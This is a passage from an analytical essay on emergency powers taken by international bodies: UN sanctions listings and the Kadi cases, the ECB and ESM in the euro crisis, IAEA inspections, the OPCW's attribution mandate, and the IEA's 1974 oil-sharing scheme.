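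A committee of all fifteen Council members keeps the list. In the early years, a state would propose a name, and the committee would add it if no member objected within a few days. Every state then had to freeze that person's money and refuse them entry or transit.

The committee did not warn people before listing them, because they could then have moved their money, and it did not disclose the evidence afterwards. People who wanted to come off the list had to persuade a government to take up their case. Every member of the committee then had to agree, including any that had proposed the name. From 2006 people could petition a UN office directly, but it only forwarded their petitions to governments. No international court could review the result. Kreuder-Sonnen recalls in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an essay on the academic website E-International Relations, that a Canadian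 court likened the system to Kafka's *The Trial*.

Defenders could again point to Chapter VII. Article 41 expressly mentions the interruption of economic relations, and freezing one person's account does far less harm than an embargo on a whole country. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties, which would include human rights treaties. Defenders also argued that the freezes were preventive, so the safeguards of a criminal trial did not apply. This argument is reasonable for a freeze of a few months, but some lasted ten years or more. Article 24 also requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes, which include respect for human rights.

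### The Kadi judgments

In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The European Union, which applied the UN list through its own regulations, froze his assets in Europe, and he sued. In 2005 the EU's lower court broadly accepted the argument from Article 103. It held that it could review measures implementing the Council's decisions only against the few rules of international law that no state may set aside.

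The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reversed this on 3 September 2008. It said it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the Council's resolution, and that no international agreement could displace the basic rights in the EU's founding treaties. The EU had told Kadi nothing about the case against him and given him no real chance to contest it. The judges annulled the freeze but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

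The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on the EU's list. He sued again and won in the lower court in September 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013. It held that EU judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid enough factual basis, and it found no evidence to support the allegations against Kadi. The UN committee had already removed him from its own list in October 2012.

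Courts elsewhere were reaching similar conclusions. *United Nations Security Council Terrorism and the Rule of Law* cites the British case *Ahmed* alongside Kadi's. In *Ahmed*, decided in January 2010, the UK Supreme Court struck down orders that ministers had used to freeze suspects' assets, because Parliament had not clearly authorised ministers to override basic rights.

None of these courts had authority over the Security Council. But the Council cannot freeze bank accounts itself and relies on governments to do so. After 2008, EU governments risked breaking either EU law or their duties under the UN Charter unless the Council changed its procedure. Britain and France, two of the Council's permanent members, were then in the EU.

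Kreuder-Sonnen treats the judgments as the most important pressure on the Council, which also faced campaigns by human rights groups and a group of like-minded states. The timing supports this, since the Council had made small reforms before 2008 but its two largest concessions came fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment and nine months after the 2010 ruling. Because the same powerful states had backed both the lists and the general laws, Kreuder-Sonnen compares the two to test a theory that emergency powers survive only if they seem proportionate.

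### The Ombudsperson

The first concession was Resolution 1904 of December 2009, which created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, questions the petitioner and reports to the committee. At first the committee could remove a name only if all its members agreed, whatever the Ombudsperson reported.

Resolution 1989 reversed this rule in June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it. A member that disagrees can still refer the case to the full Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, but it can no longer block a removal quietly in committee. The Court of Justice still found in 2013 that the reformed procedure did not provide effective judicial protection.

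People who use the procedure usually succeed. Malanjum (2024), *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, reports that the office had accepted 111 petitions since it began. The committee had decided 102 of these after a full review, granting 71 and refusing 31. As a result, 66 people and 28 organisations had come off the list. The Ombudsperson asks whether there are grounds for a listing today, and some petitioners may have changed, so these figures do not prove that 71 listings were wrong from the start. But under the old rules, a single objection could have kept any of the successful petitioners on the list.

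Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson in January 2022, according to European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022). The office has clear weaknesses. It depends on what governments choose to tell it, and seven states never replied in the two cases it completed in the six months before that report. It received no new petitions in that period, which Malanjum thinks may be because many listed people do not know it exists. He has also asked for more independence. The office covers only the ISIL and al-Qaida list, so people on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use it.

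The committee still regularly uses its power to list people. It added another man on 26 March 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026). The reforms restricted how the Council uses the lists but left the lists in place, although Kreuder-Sonnen calls the reforms a rollback. They are also less secure than the sanctions, which continue until the Council ends them. The Ombudsperson's mandate expires in June 2027 unless the Council votes to renew it, as Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734* notes.

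## The European Union in the euro crisis

The European Union's members amended a treaty to support the rescue measures of the euro crisis, whereas UN members never amended the Charter to cover peacekeeping or the Security Council's general laws. The EU's own judges also reviewed the rescue measures when opponents sued. The amendment and the rulings protected the institutions that had acted, but did much less for the people who lived under the rescue terms.

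### The two bans

The countries that use the euro share a central bank, the European Central Bank (ECB), but each has its own budget. The negotiators of the 1992 Maastricht Treaty worried that a government might borrow recklessly and leave its partners to pay its debts, so they agreed on two bans, which are now in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 123 forbids the ECB and national central banks to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. Article 125, the "no bail-out clause", forbids the EU and its member states to take over another member state's debts. In theory, investors would then charge a careless government more interest, which would force it to control its spending.

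For most of the 2000s, investors charged Greece almost the same interest rate as Germany. In October 2009, a new Greek government revealed that the deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported. By the spring of 2010, Greece could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford, and investors were starting to doubt that other countries could repay their debts.

### Loans, bond purchases and a promise

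In May 2010 the other euro countries promised Greece €80 billion in loans, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) added €30 billion. A week later, European governments agreed on two temporary funds, together worth up to €500 billion, for any other euro country in financial trouble. The larger fund was a company owned by the euro countries, outside the EU's legal framework. The smaller one belonged to the EU and relied on Article 122(2), under which the EU may help a state facing "natural disasters or exceptional occurrences beyond its control". That wording fits a debt crisis poorly, though it fits some countries' troubles better than others.

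At the same time, the ECB began buying the bonds of troubled governments. It bought them from investors who already held them, which Article 123 does not expressly forbid. By early 2012 it owned about €220 billion worth. Its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, openly called this an "exceptional intervention". Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the bank had become a lender of last resort to governments, a role that the treaties had fairly explicitly denied it.

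The purchases did not end the panic. In July 2012 Spain was paying more than 7% to borrow for ten years. On 26 July Trichet's successor, Mario Draghi, told investors in London that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 6 September the bank adopted the Outright Monetary Transactions programme, under which it could buy unlimited amounts of selected governments' bonds, as EU Law Radar's *Case C-62/14, Gauweiler* explains. A government would first have to accept conditions from one of the European rescue funds. The ECB has never bought a bond under this programme, but borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell sharply once investors believed it would.

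Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, opposed the ECB's purchases in public. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, most euro governments, including Germany's, supported them behind the scenes.

### The Troika

Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus received rescue loans in instalments, on conditions that the European Commission, the ECB and the IMF (the "Troika") negotiated and monitored. The conditions covered health care, education and labour law as well as budgets, and some required cuts in minimum wages or limits on collective bargaining. In 2015 the creditors also made Greece agree to let the institutions review, and potentially veto, its economic and financial legislation. Kreuder-Sonnen wrote in 2019 that this veto still existed, but the loan programme behind it had ended in August 2018.

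The ECB's bond purchases mainly widened its own functions, while the Troika intruded much further on the rights of states and citizens. Kreuder-Sonnen writes that the Troika got this power by "informal delegation" from the lending governments, led by Germany, which wanted harsh terms and preferred to have technical institutions impose them.

### The amendment and the new treaty

Germany wanted a permanent rescue fund to have a firmer legal basis, partly because it feared a defeat in its constitutional court. In October 2010 EU leaders agreed to seek a limited treaty change. They chose a simplified procedure, which requires the leaders to decide unanimously and every member state to approve the change, and which cannot be used to give the EU new powers. The European Parliament could give an opinion but had no vote.

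On 25 March 2011 the leaders added a paragraph to Article 136. It allows the euro countries to set up a fund for use "if indispensable to safeguard the stability of the euro area as a whole", and makes any help subject to "strict conditionality". The seventeen euro countries created the fund, the European Stability Mechanism, through a separate treaty signed in February 2012, with €500 billion to lend.

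The fund's members normally decide unanimously. If the Commission and the ECB both conclude that delay would threaten the euro area, members can approve a loan with 85% of the votes. Each country's votes depend on how much capital it has put in, so Germany, France and Italy can each still block a loan, but a small country cannot.

The Mechanism's treaty took effect in September 2012, once countries with 90% of the capital had ratified it. The amendment to Article 136 had to be ratified by all 27 EU members and took effect only in May 2013. By then the Mechanism had already lent Spain money to rescue its banks.

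### The *Pringle* judgment

Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Irish parliament, went to court in April 2012 to stop Ireland from joining the Mechanism. The Irish Supreme Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled against Pringle in less than four months. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland* (2012) gives these reasons:

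- The Mechanism belongs to economic policy, which member states largely control. Only monetary policy is reserved for the EU, and its main aim is stable prices.
- Article 123 binds central banks, so governments may lend to one another.
- Article 125 forbids a state to take over another's debts, but a loan creates a new debt that the borrower must repay. The ban exists to keep budgets sound, so the conditions of a loan must push the borrower towards a sound budget.
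- The euro countries could always have set up such a fund. The amendment merely confirmed this, so they did not have to wait for it.

The reading of Article 125 is reasonable, because Article 122(2) expressly allows the EU to help a state in difficulty, which would make little sense if Article 125 banned all help. The last point is harder to reconcile with what the leaders had done, since *Contradiction, Circumvention and Conceptual Gymnastics* notes that they had themselves spoken of the "treaty change required" for a permanent fund. A commentator on European Law Blog thought the stakes were too high for any other outcome, but saw "serious legal acrobatics" in the reasoning (*To bail out or not to bail out*, 2012).

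The judgment also made the lawfulness of the loans depend partly on strict conditions. Opponents of austerity had been able to argue that the Troika's terms were a political choice, but after the judgment, governments that lent without conditions on the borrower's budget would have risked breaking Article 125.

Pringle also argued that a fund outside EU law would escape the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court held that the Charter did not apply to member states when they set up the Mechanism. In 2016 it partly closed this gap in a case that Cypriot bank customers brought and lost. It held that the Charter still binds the Commission when it works for the Mechanism, and that people can sue the Commission for damages.

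### *Gauweiler* and the limits on the ECB

Peter Gauweiler, a conservative German politician, challenged the ECB's 2012 programme in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. The German judges thought the programme probably exceeded the bank's powers, but they referred the case to the Court of Justice before ruling. This was their first referral to it, according to White & Case's *EU Court of Justice finds OMT programme for purchase of government bonds*.

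In June 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the programme. The ECB had argued that fear that the euro would break up was driving up interest rates in some countries, so its rate cuts were not working there. The court accepted that correcting this was monetary policy, even if it also helped governments, and gave the bank wide discretion on such technical questions. To comply with Article 123, the ECB must wait for a time after a government issues a bond before buying it, and must not let investors count on a purchase. Hinarejos, in *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme*, stresses that the approval depends on such safeguards.

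This result fits poorly with *Pringle*. Under the two rulings, the Stability Mechanism conducts economic policy when it buys a Spanish bond from an investor, while the ECB conducts monetary policy by buying the same bond. The court separates the two by their aims, and an institution has considerable freedom to describe its own aims. The International Court of Justice's 1962 opinion on peacekeeping costs has a similar weakness. The ban on letting investors count on purchases is also strange for a programme that calmed markets because investors trusted Draghi's promise.

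### The German ruling of 2020

The German constitutional court accepted *Gauweiler* in 2016, but on 5 May 2020 it rejected a 2018 judgment in which the Court of Justice had approved a different ECB programme. Under that programme, begun in 2015 to raise inflation, the euro area's central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of public debt. The German judges held, by seven votes to one, that the ECB had not shown it had weighed the programme's benefits against its economic side effects, such as losses for savers. They also held that the Court of Justice had exceeded its own powers by approving the programme with so little scrutiny, so its judgment did not bind them on this point.

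The judges ruled that the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed within three months that the programme was proportionate. Like the Security Council with its sanctions lists, the ECB depended on a national institution that had to obey its country's courts. But this time the pressure only led the ECB to explain itself. It let the German government and parliament see internal documents, parliament declared itself satisfied in July, and the purchases continued.

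The German judges were right that *Gauweiler* had left the ECB largely to police itself. Their remedy was dangerous, though, because an EU in which each country's judges decide which rulings bind them would soon have no shared law. The Commission began proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German government formally affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

### Who benefited and who paid

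The best defence of the rescue is that the currency survived. No country left the euro, and several more have joined since 2010. The evidence is strongest for Draghi's promise, since borrowing costs fell soon after it without any bond purchases. The first loans to Greece are also easy to defend, because a sudden default in May 2010 could have caused banks across Europe to fail.

The Troika's terms are harder to justify. The Greek economy shrank by about a quarter, and unemployment passed 27% in 2013. That year the IMF admitted to notable failures in its first Greek programme and said that cutting Greece's debt earlier would have been better for Greece. Instead, private creditors collected repayments for almost two years, partly out of the rescue loans, before those who remained took large losses in 2012. If an emergency measure must be a last resort, the programme hardly qualifies, because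 the Troika rejected a less harmful alternative.

The lenders also had a case, because their taxpayers carried the risk and some were poorer than the Greeks they were helping. Slovakia's government fell in October 2011 over a vote to enlarge one of the temporary rescue funds. Voters in such countries could reasonably expect conditions on the loans, and the borrowing governments did sign the agreements.

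Ireland and Greece agreed to their rescue programmes under heavy pressure. In November 2010 Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, warned Ireland's finance minister that the bank would approve more emergency lending to Irish banks only if Ireland asked for a rescue. In June 2015, after the Greek government called a referendum on its creditors' terms, the ECB refused to raise the limit on emergency lending to Greek banks, and the banks closed. About 61% of voters rejected the terms. Eight days later their government agreed to a new programme that was at least as strict.

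### Article 122 since 2020

In December 2010 EU leaders agreed to stop using Article 122(2) to protect the euro, because they meant the Stability Mechanism to replace it for that purpose. But in July 2015 they used the old EU fund to give Greece a short-term loan of about €7 billion. Since then governments have relied more on Article 122(1), which lets the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation". The Council needs only a qualified majority, and the European Parliament has no vote.

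*Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) counts five regulations based on Article 122 from 2010 until early 2022, three of them for the pandemic and the recovery from it. Six more followed in 2022 and 2023, mostly on energy after Russia invaded Ukraine. These included a target to cut gas use by 15%, a cap on some electricity producers' revenue and a levy on energy companies' excess profits, according to the Italian law blog Diritti Comparati.

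On 12 December 2025 the Council used the article to keep about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets frozen. The EU had frozen them in 2022 as a foreign policy sanction, which all 27 governments had to renew every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have ended the freeze alone by refusing. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) calls the new ban on transfers temporary but sets no end date. The ban is to last until Russia stops the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy. The Commission must review the ban every year, but ending it takes a new proposal and a qualified majority, so a single government can no longer end the freeze.

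The Council reasoned that Russia would spend the money on the war and on sabotage in Europe, damaging the EU's economy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still foreign policy, so it needed unanimity. That objection is strong because almost any foreign threat has economic effects, so governments could use the Council's argument to avoid a veto on many other questions. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly saw this risk. They declared that the decision should not set a precedent, much as Algeria had done when it voted for Resolution 1540.

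Russia's central bank sued in February 2026, arguing among other things that the Council avoided a unanimous vote, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court*. In October, EU judges allowed twelve member states to take part in the case, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026).

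The European Parliament has mostly supported what these measures do but objected to being left out of the decisions. In May 2025 the Council used Article 122, the emergency clause, to create SAFE, a fund of up to €150 billion in loans for buying weapons. Eunews reported that the Parliament's legal affairs committee voted 20 to 0, with three abstentions, to recommend a lawsuit. The Parliament sued that August. It argues that SAFE is industrial policy for the defence sector, so the Council should have used the ordinary article on industry, under which the Parliament votes on laws. It also says the Council did not give adequate reasons for using Article 122.

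In April 2026, while the Parliament's suit was still pending, Finabel (2026), a European military research centre, described it as a test of how far Article 122 reaches. The Parliament wants a say in future emergencies. Its suit does not suspend the loans, which might stay in place even if the Parliament wins, because EU judges can annul a law and preserve its effects.

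## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

Unlike the European Central Bank, which could calm markets from its own offices, arms inspectors need access to places that governments want to keep secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), often proposed as a model for an AI agency, checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Both bodies found that their powers were too weak to expose a government that cheated. The IAEA asked each state to agree to stronger inspections, while the OPCW's members gave it a new power in a vote that Russia still calls unlawful.

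### The Chernobyl conventions

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. On 26 September, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. One requires a state to give prompt notice of a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross its borders and endanger people elsewhere. The other sets out how states can ask for help and provide it.

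The notification convention took effect within about a month and the assistance convention in February 1987. Governments moved this fast partly because they gave up little. The state that has the accident judges whether it is serious enough to report. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may. No state has to ask for help, and a state that receives a request can refuse it. The IAEA passes on notices and requests but gained no right to send anyone to investigate, and its safety standards for reactors remained advisory. A government that kept quiet as the Soviet Union did would now be breaking a rule, but its neighbours might still have to discover the accident themselves.

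### Iraq, North Korea and special inspections

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections under a standard agreement. Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration, mostly at agreed points in declared buildings. Iraq accepted these inspections, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to open any site to inspection. Inspectors then found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha they had never entered.

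The standard agreement already allowed the IAEA to request a special inspection if it considered a state's information inadequate. Such an inspection may go beyond the places inspectors routinely visit. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states, reaffirmed that this right extends to sites a government has not declared. The Board needed no new treaty, because the agreements apply to all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. This modest interpretation was much easier to defend than the UN General Assembly's claim in 1950 that it could recommend armed force.

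North Korea soon tested the IAEA's power to demand special inspections. Its safeguards agreement with the agency took effect in April 1992, and inspectors' samples suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May only called on it to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

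The IAEA had a sound legal right to request a special inspection, but that right had little effect without a Security Council willing to enforce it. The IAEA has been wary of requesting such inspections since. In 2011 its Board reported Syria to the Council over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier, although the IAEA had never requested a special inspection there.

### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

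In 1993 the IAEA's secretariat began a wider reform programme called "93+2", which it hoped to finish within two years, in time for a conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its staff sorted the possible measures by whether existing agreements already allowed them. In 1995 the Board let the secretariat start on those that were already allowed, and member states negotiated over the rest.

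| What inspectors needed | Allowed under existing agreements | Required new consent |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Swabs for traces of nuclear material at places they could already visit | Samples from other locations |
| Access | Some unannounced inspections at agreed points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site, at two hours' notice during a visit and otherwise usually 24 hours |
| Information | Earlier details of new facilities, and wider use of public sources | Declarations on uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts |

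By separating the measures that needed states' consent from those that did not, the IAEA avoided the dispute that follows most authority leaps, over whether a body is interpreting its powers or adding to them. The secretariat could also improve inspections at once, without waiting for every government to agree. In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text for the measures that needed consent. *Additional Protocol* (2021), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that each state concludes its own protocol with the IAEA, which allows inspectors to give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

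At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%) had both the standard agreement and the protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the standard agreement, and four had neither.

The protocol is now widely accepted, but that took 27 years, and a state with something to hide can stay out. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily until 2006, and again from 2016 to 2021. It stopped both times during disputes over its nuclear programme, when inspectors most needed access. Some governments also resist on principle. Brazil opposes making a voluntary protocol the standard for inspections, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website on disarmament.

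Even small corrections are slow by this route. States with very little nuclear material can have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual inspection rules. In 2005 the Board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. The IAEA reported that four states switched to the stricter version in 2024 and two more gave up their protocols, but 15 still had the original. The IAEA has gained some leverage by no longer drawing conclusions about whether those 15 are keeping their promises.

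### Special procedures for Syria

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an opposition-held area near Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September, under Russian and American pressure, to avert air strikes by the United States and its allies (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, adopted special procedures for Syria. The procedures applied at once, although the Convention would not take effect for Syria until mid-October. Syria had to destroy its weapons by mid-2014, whereas the Convention had given its original members ten years. Inspectors could also visit any site that another member linked to the weapons programme, unless the OPCW's Director-General thought the visit unwarranted.

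The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly allowed part of the plan, because it lets the Executive Council decide how states that join late must destroy their weapons and how inspectors will check. But the plan also required shipping chemicals abroad during a civil war, and the Convention forbids states to transfer chemical weapons to anyone. The Security Council authorised the transfers in Resolution 2118 on the same night that the Executive Council adopted the plan. It also obliged Syria to cooperate and threatened measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not.

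Nobody seriously disputed these powers, because Syria's government had agreed to them, its main ally had helped design them, and the Security Council had backed them. *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (Meier, 2018) describes the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tons of chemical agents as an unprecedented multilateral operation. The special procedures were meant for a short emergency, but the OPCW was still producing the monthly reports they require in May 2026 (*Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026).

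Syria had not declared everything, and chemical attacks continued. In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission, which could establish whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council gave the task of identifying those responsible to a joint body of the OPCW and the UN. The joint body blamed Syrian government forces for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the body's mandate.

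### The vote of June 2018

Britain then took the question to the Conference of the States Parties, where every OPCW member has one vote and none has a veto. The United States had similarly moved the Korean question from the Security Council to the General Assembly in 1950. On 27 June 2018, after rejecting five amendments, the Conference adopted a British draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

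The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. It covered attacks that the fact-finding mission had confirmed or found likely, and cases on which the joint body had not reported. If any other member asked, the Director-General could also help it identify the perpetrators of an attack on its territory.

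The vote met the Convention's requirement of two-thirds of members present and voting, since abstentions do not count. But the 82 votes in favour came from well under half of the OPCW's 193 members. Meier notes that the OPCW normally decides by consensus and had never made such a radical change by majority vote. India, which voted against, feared that the decision would give the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers", according to the Synergia Foundation's *OPCW*.

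### Whether the Conference had the power

Russia argued that the decision exceeded the OPCW's legal powers. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) said that no organ of the OPCW has a mandate to assign responsibility for breaking the Convention, so members could create one only by amending the Convention. It also said that blaming a state is part of taking coercive measures against it, and that only the Security Council may take such measures.

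Members can adopt an ordinary amendment only if a majority of all parties vote for it and none votes against it. Either Russia or Syria could therefore have blocked an amendment by itself, much as Russia had blocked the joint body in the Security Council. This explains why the majority looked for the power in the existing text, though it does not make Russia's legal argument wrong.

The majority relied mainly on Article VIII of the Convention, under which the Conference oversees how members carry out the treaty, reviews their compliance and acts to promote the treaty's purpose. The Conference may also delegate functions to the Secretariat. The decision also cites a paragraph in the Convention's verification annex that requires a team investigating an alleged attack to report anything it learns that might identify the origin of the weapons.

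Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, makes a more careful case against the decision than Russia did. He accepts that the OPCW's general task may be wide enough to include naming perpetrators, and that naming them is not enforcement, so the Security Council has no monopoly on it. His main objection is that the decision upsets the balance between the OPCW's organs. The Convention gives the Secretariat a technical role and requires it to bring unresolved doubts about compliance to the Executive Council. In his view, the Conference could perhaps have set up its own investigating body, but could not give the task to the Secretariat. He also argues that checking what weapons a state possesses is a different task from assigning blame for their use.

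The majority has the better argument. The annex on alleged use plainly covers attacks as well as stockpiles, and Article VIII expressly lets the Conference delegate functions. The investigators only report facts, and the Executive Council and the Conference judge whether a state has broken the treaty. But Orakhelashvili is right that the decision set few limits on how the Secretariat would do the work. Meier supported the decision but warned that it moved the boundary between technical inspection and political judgement, and risked drawing the Secretariat into politics. No international court has ruled on the dispute.

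### What the investigators found

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. By January 2026 it had issued five reports on seven attacks:

| Report | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, three attacks in March 2017 | Syrian air force, sarin twice and chlorine once |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Syrian air force, chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force, chlorine, 43 people killed |
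| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State group, sulphur mustard |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Syrian air force, chlorine, at least 35 people injured |

The team names a party as the perpetrator if it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that party was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would use. It cannot compel anyone to give evidence, and Syria did not cooperate until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The team relied on witnesses, satellite images, weapon fragments and laboratory tests. According to the OPCW (2026), the team had full access to Syria for the first time for the Kafr Zeita report, and it reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. The finding against the Islamic State group also makes it harder to claim that the team looked only for evidence against Assad.

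### Who accepted the new power

The opponents first contested the funding, as the Soviet Union had done over peacekeeping. In October 2018 the OPCW's draft budget, which included money for the new task, received 27 votes in favour and five against in the Executive Council, one short of the 28 it needed. In November the full Conference passed it by 99 votes to 27, and rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a working group to review how to carry out the June decision. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* traces these votes and describes a third group of members that kept quiet because they had no strong view or saw no way to reconcile the two sides. India still objected to the new power but abstained on the budget because it supported the OPCW's other work, according to the Indian Embassy in the Netherlands (2018).

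In July 2020, after the team had reported, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons behind the Ltamenah attacks and correct its earlier declaration. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The OPCW had never done this to a member before. Nine fewer states voted against than in 2018, but more abstained, so some earlier opponents had probably become reluctant rather than supportive.

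Assad's government dismissed the Saraqib report as "fabricated", and Russia called the first report baseless. Syria changed its position only when a new government took power. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* recounts that the new authorities recognised all the OPCW's mandates, including the investigators', in February 2025. The new authorities opened sites and records, and in May 2026 OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*.

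The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 open questions about its declaration remained. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision. The Conference's 2021 decision had required Syria to finish correcting its declaration first, but the Conference changed its own rules in November 2025 to allow the Council to act sooner. The consensus is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because Russia had lost its Council seat in 2023 and failed to win it back.

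Russia has not accepted the investigators' mandate. After Assad fell, its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council that the team was still illegal despite Syria's new cooperation (*Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*). In October 2025 Russia's OPCW representative repeated that naming perpetrators goes beyond the Convention, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). The investigators' power rests on Article VIII and on most members' willingness to use it, since there is no subsequent practice that establishes the agreement of all the parties.

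### Consent or a vote

The OPCW's members replaced the vetoed investigation in seven months, and their decision applied to Syria even though Syria had voted against it. The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to produce a model protocol, which still binds only the states that accept it. But the protocol gives inspectors access in those states, whereas OPCW investigators had to work on their first four reports from outside Syria despite the vote.

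A majority can therefore authorise an organisation to do work that its own staff can carry out, such as testing samples and publishing conclusions. WHO's members did much the same when they let it use unofficial reports of outbreaks. Where access depends on the government concerned, a majority vote is not enough. The Board's right to a special inspection was undisputed, but it did not get inspectors into the sites at Yongbyon.

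The vote also damaged the OPCW's relations with Russia, which now rejects much of its ordinary technical work in Syria as well. TASS's *Russian Security Council highlights political bias of OPCW technical mission in Syria* reported that in April 2026 Russia's national security council accused the Secretariat of siding with the West. The 2018 decision is only partly to blame, since Russia had attacked the joint body in the same terms before vetoing it. The IAEA's slower route gave governments less reason to object, but it also let them keep inspectors out.

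The OPCW may soon use its power against Russia itself. Laboratories working with the OPCW have confirmed tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench where Ukraine says a Russian drone dropped a grenade in September 2024. The Convention bans tear gas in warfare. Russia denies using illegal munitions. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the EU called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Russia says the 2018 decision concerned only Syria, but the decision's text also allows the Director-General to help any member investigating an attack on its own territory. Ukraine could ask for that help without Russia's consent.

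## Emergency powers agreed in advance: oil sharing and the UN Emergency Platform

Russia still disputes the OPCW investigators' mandate, which the other members created during a crisis and over Russia's objections. Governments can try to avoid such quarrels by agreeing on emergency powers beforehand. In 1974 a group of oil-importing countries accepted a scheme that could force them to cut fuel consumption and share oil. Fifty years later, the UN's members refused to give the Secretary-General standing authority to bring governments and agencies together in a global crisis, a much milder power.

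### The 1974 agreement

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries because of Western support for Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Importing countries bid against one another, and some European governments were reluctant to share oil openly with the Netherlands because they feared being embargoed too.

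On 18 November 1974, sixteen governments signed an agreement to share oil in the next emergency, under a scheme run by the new International Energy Agency (IEA). A note to the reprinted *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1975) records that Norway and France attended the Washington conference that led to the agreement but did not sign it. France feared a confrontation with the producers and joined only in 1992. Norway was about to become a large oil exporter, so it had less to gain from a promise to share.

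The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), an amended version of the treaty, sets out these steps:

1. Each member keeps emergency reserves equal to 90 days of its net oil imports (60 days at first) and has a plan ready for cutting consumption.
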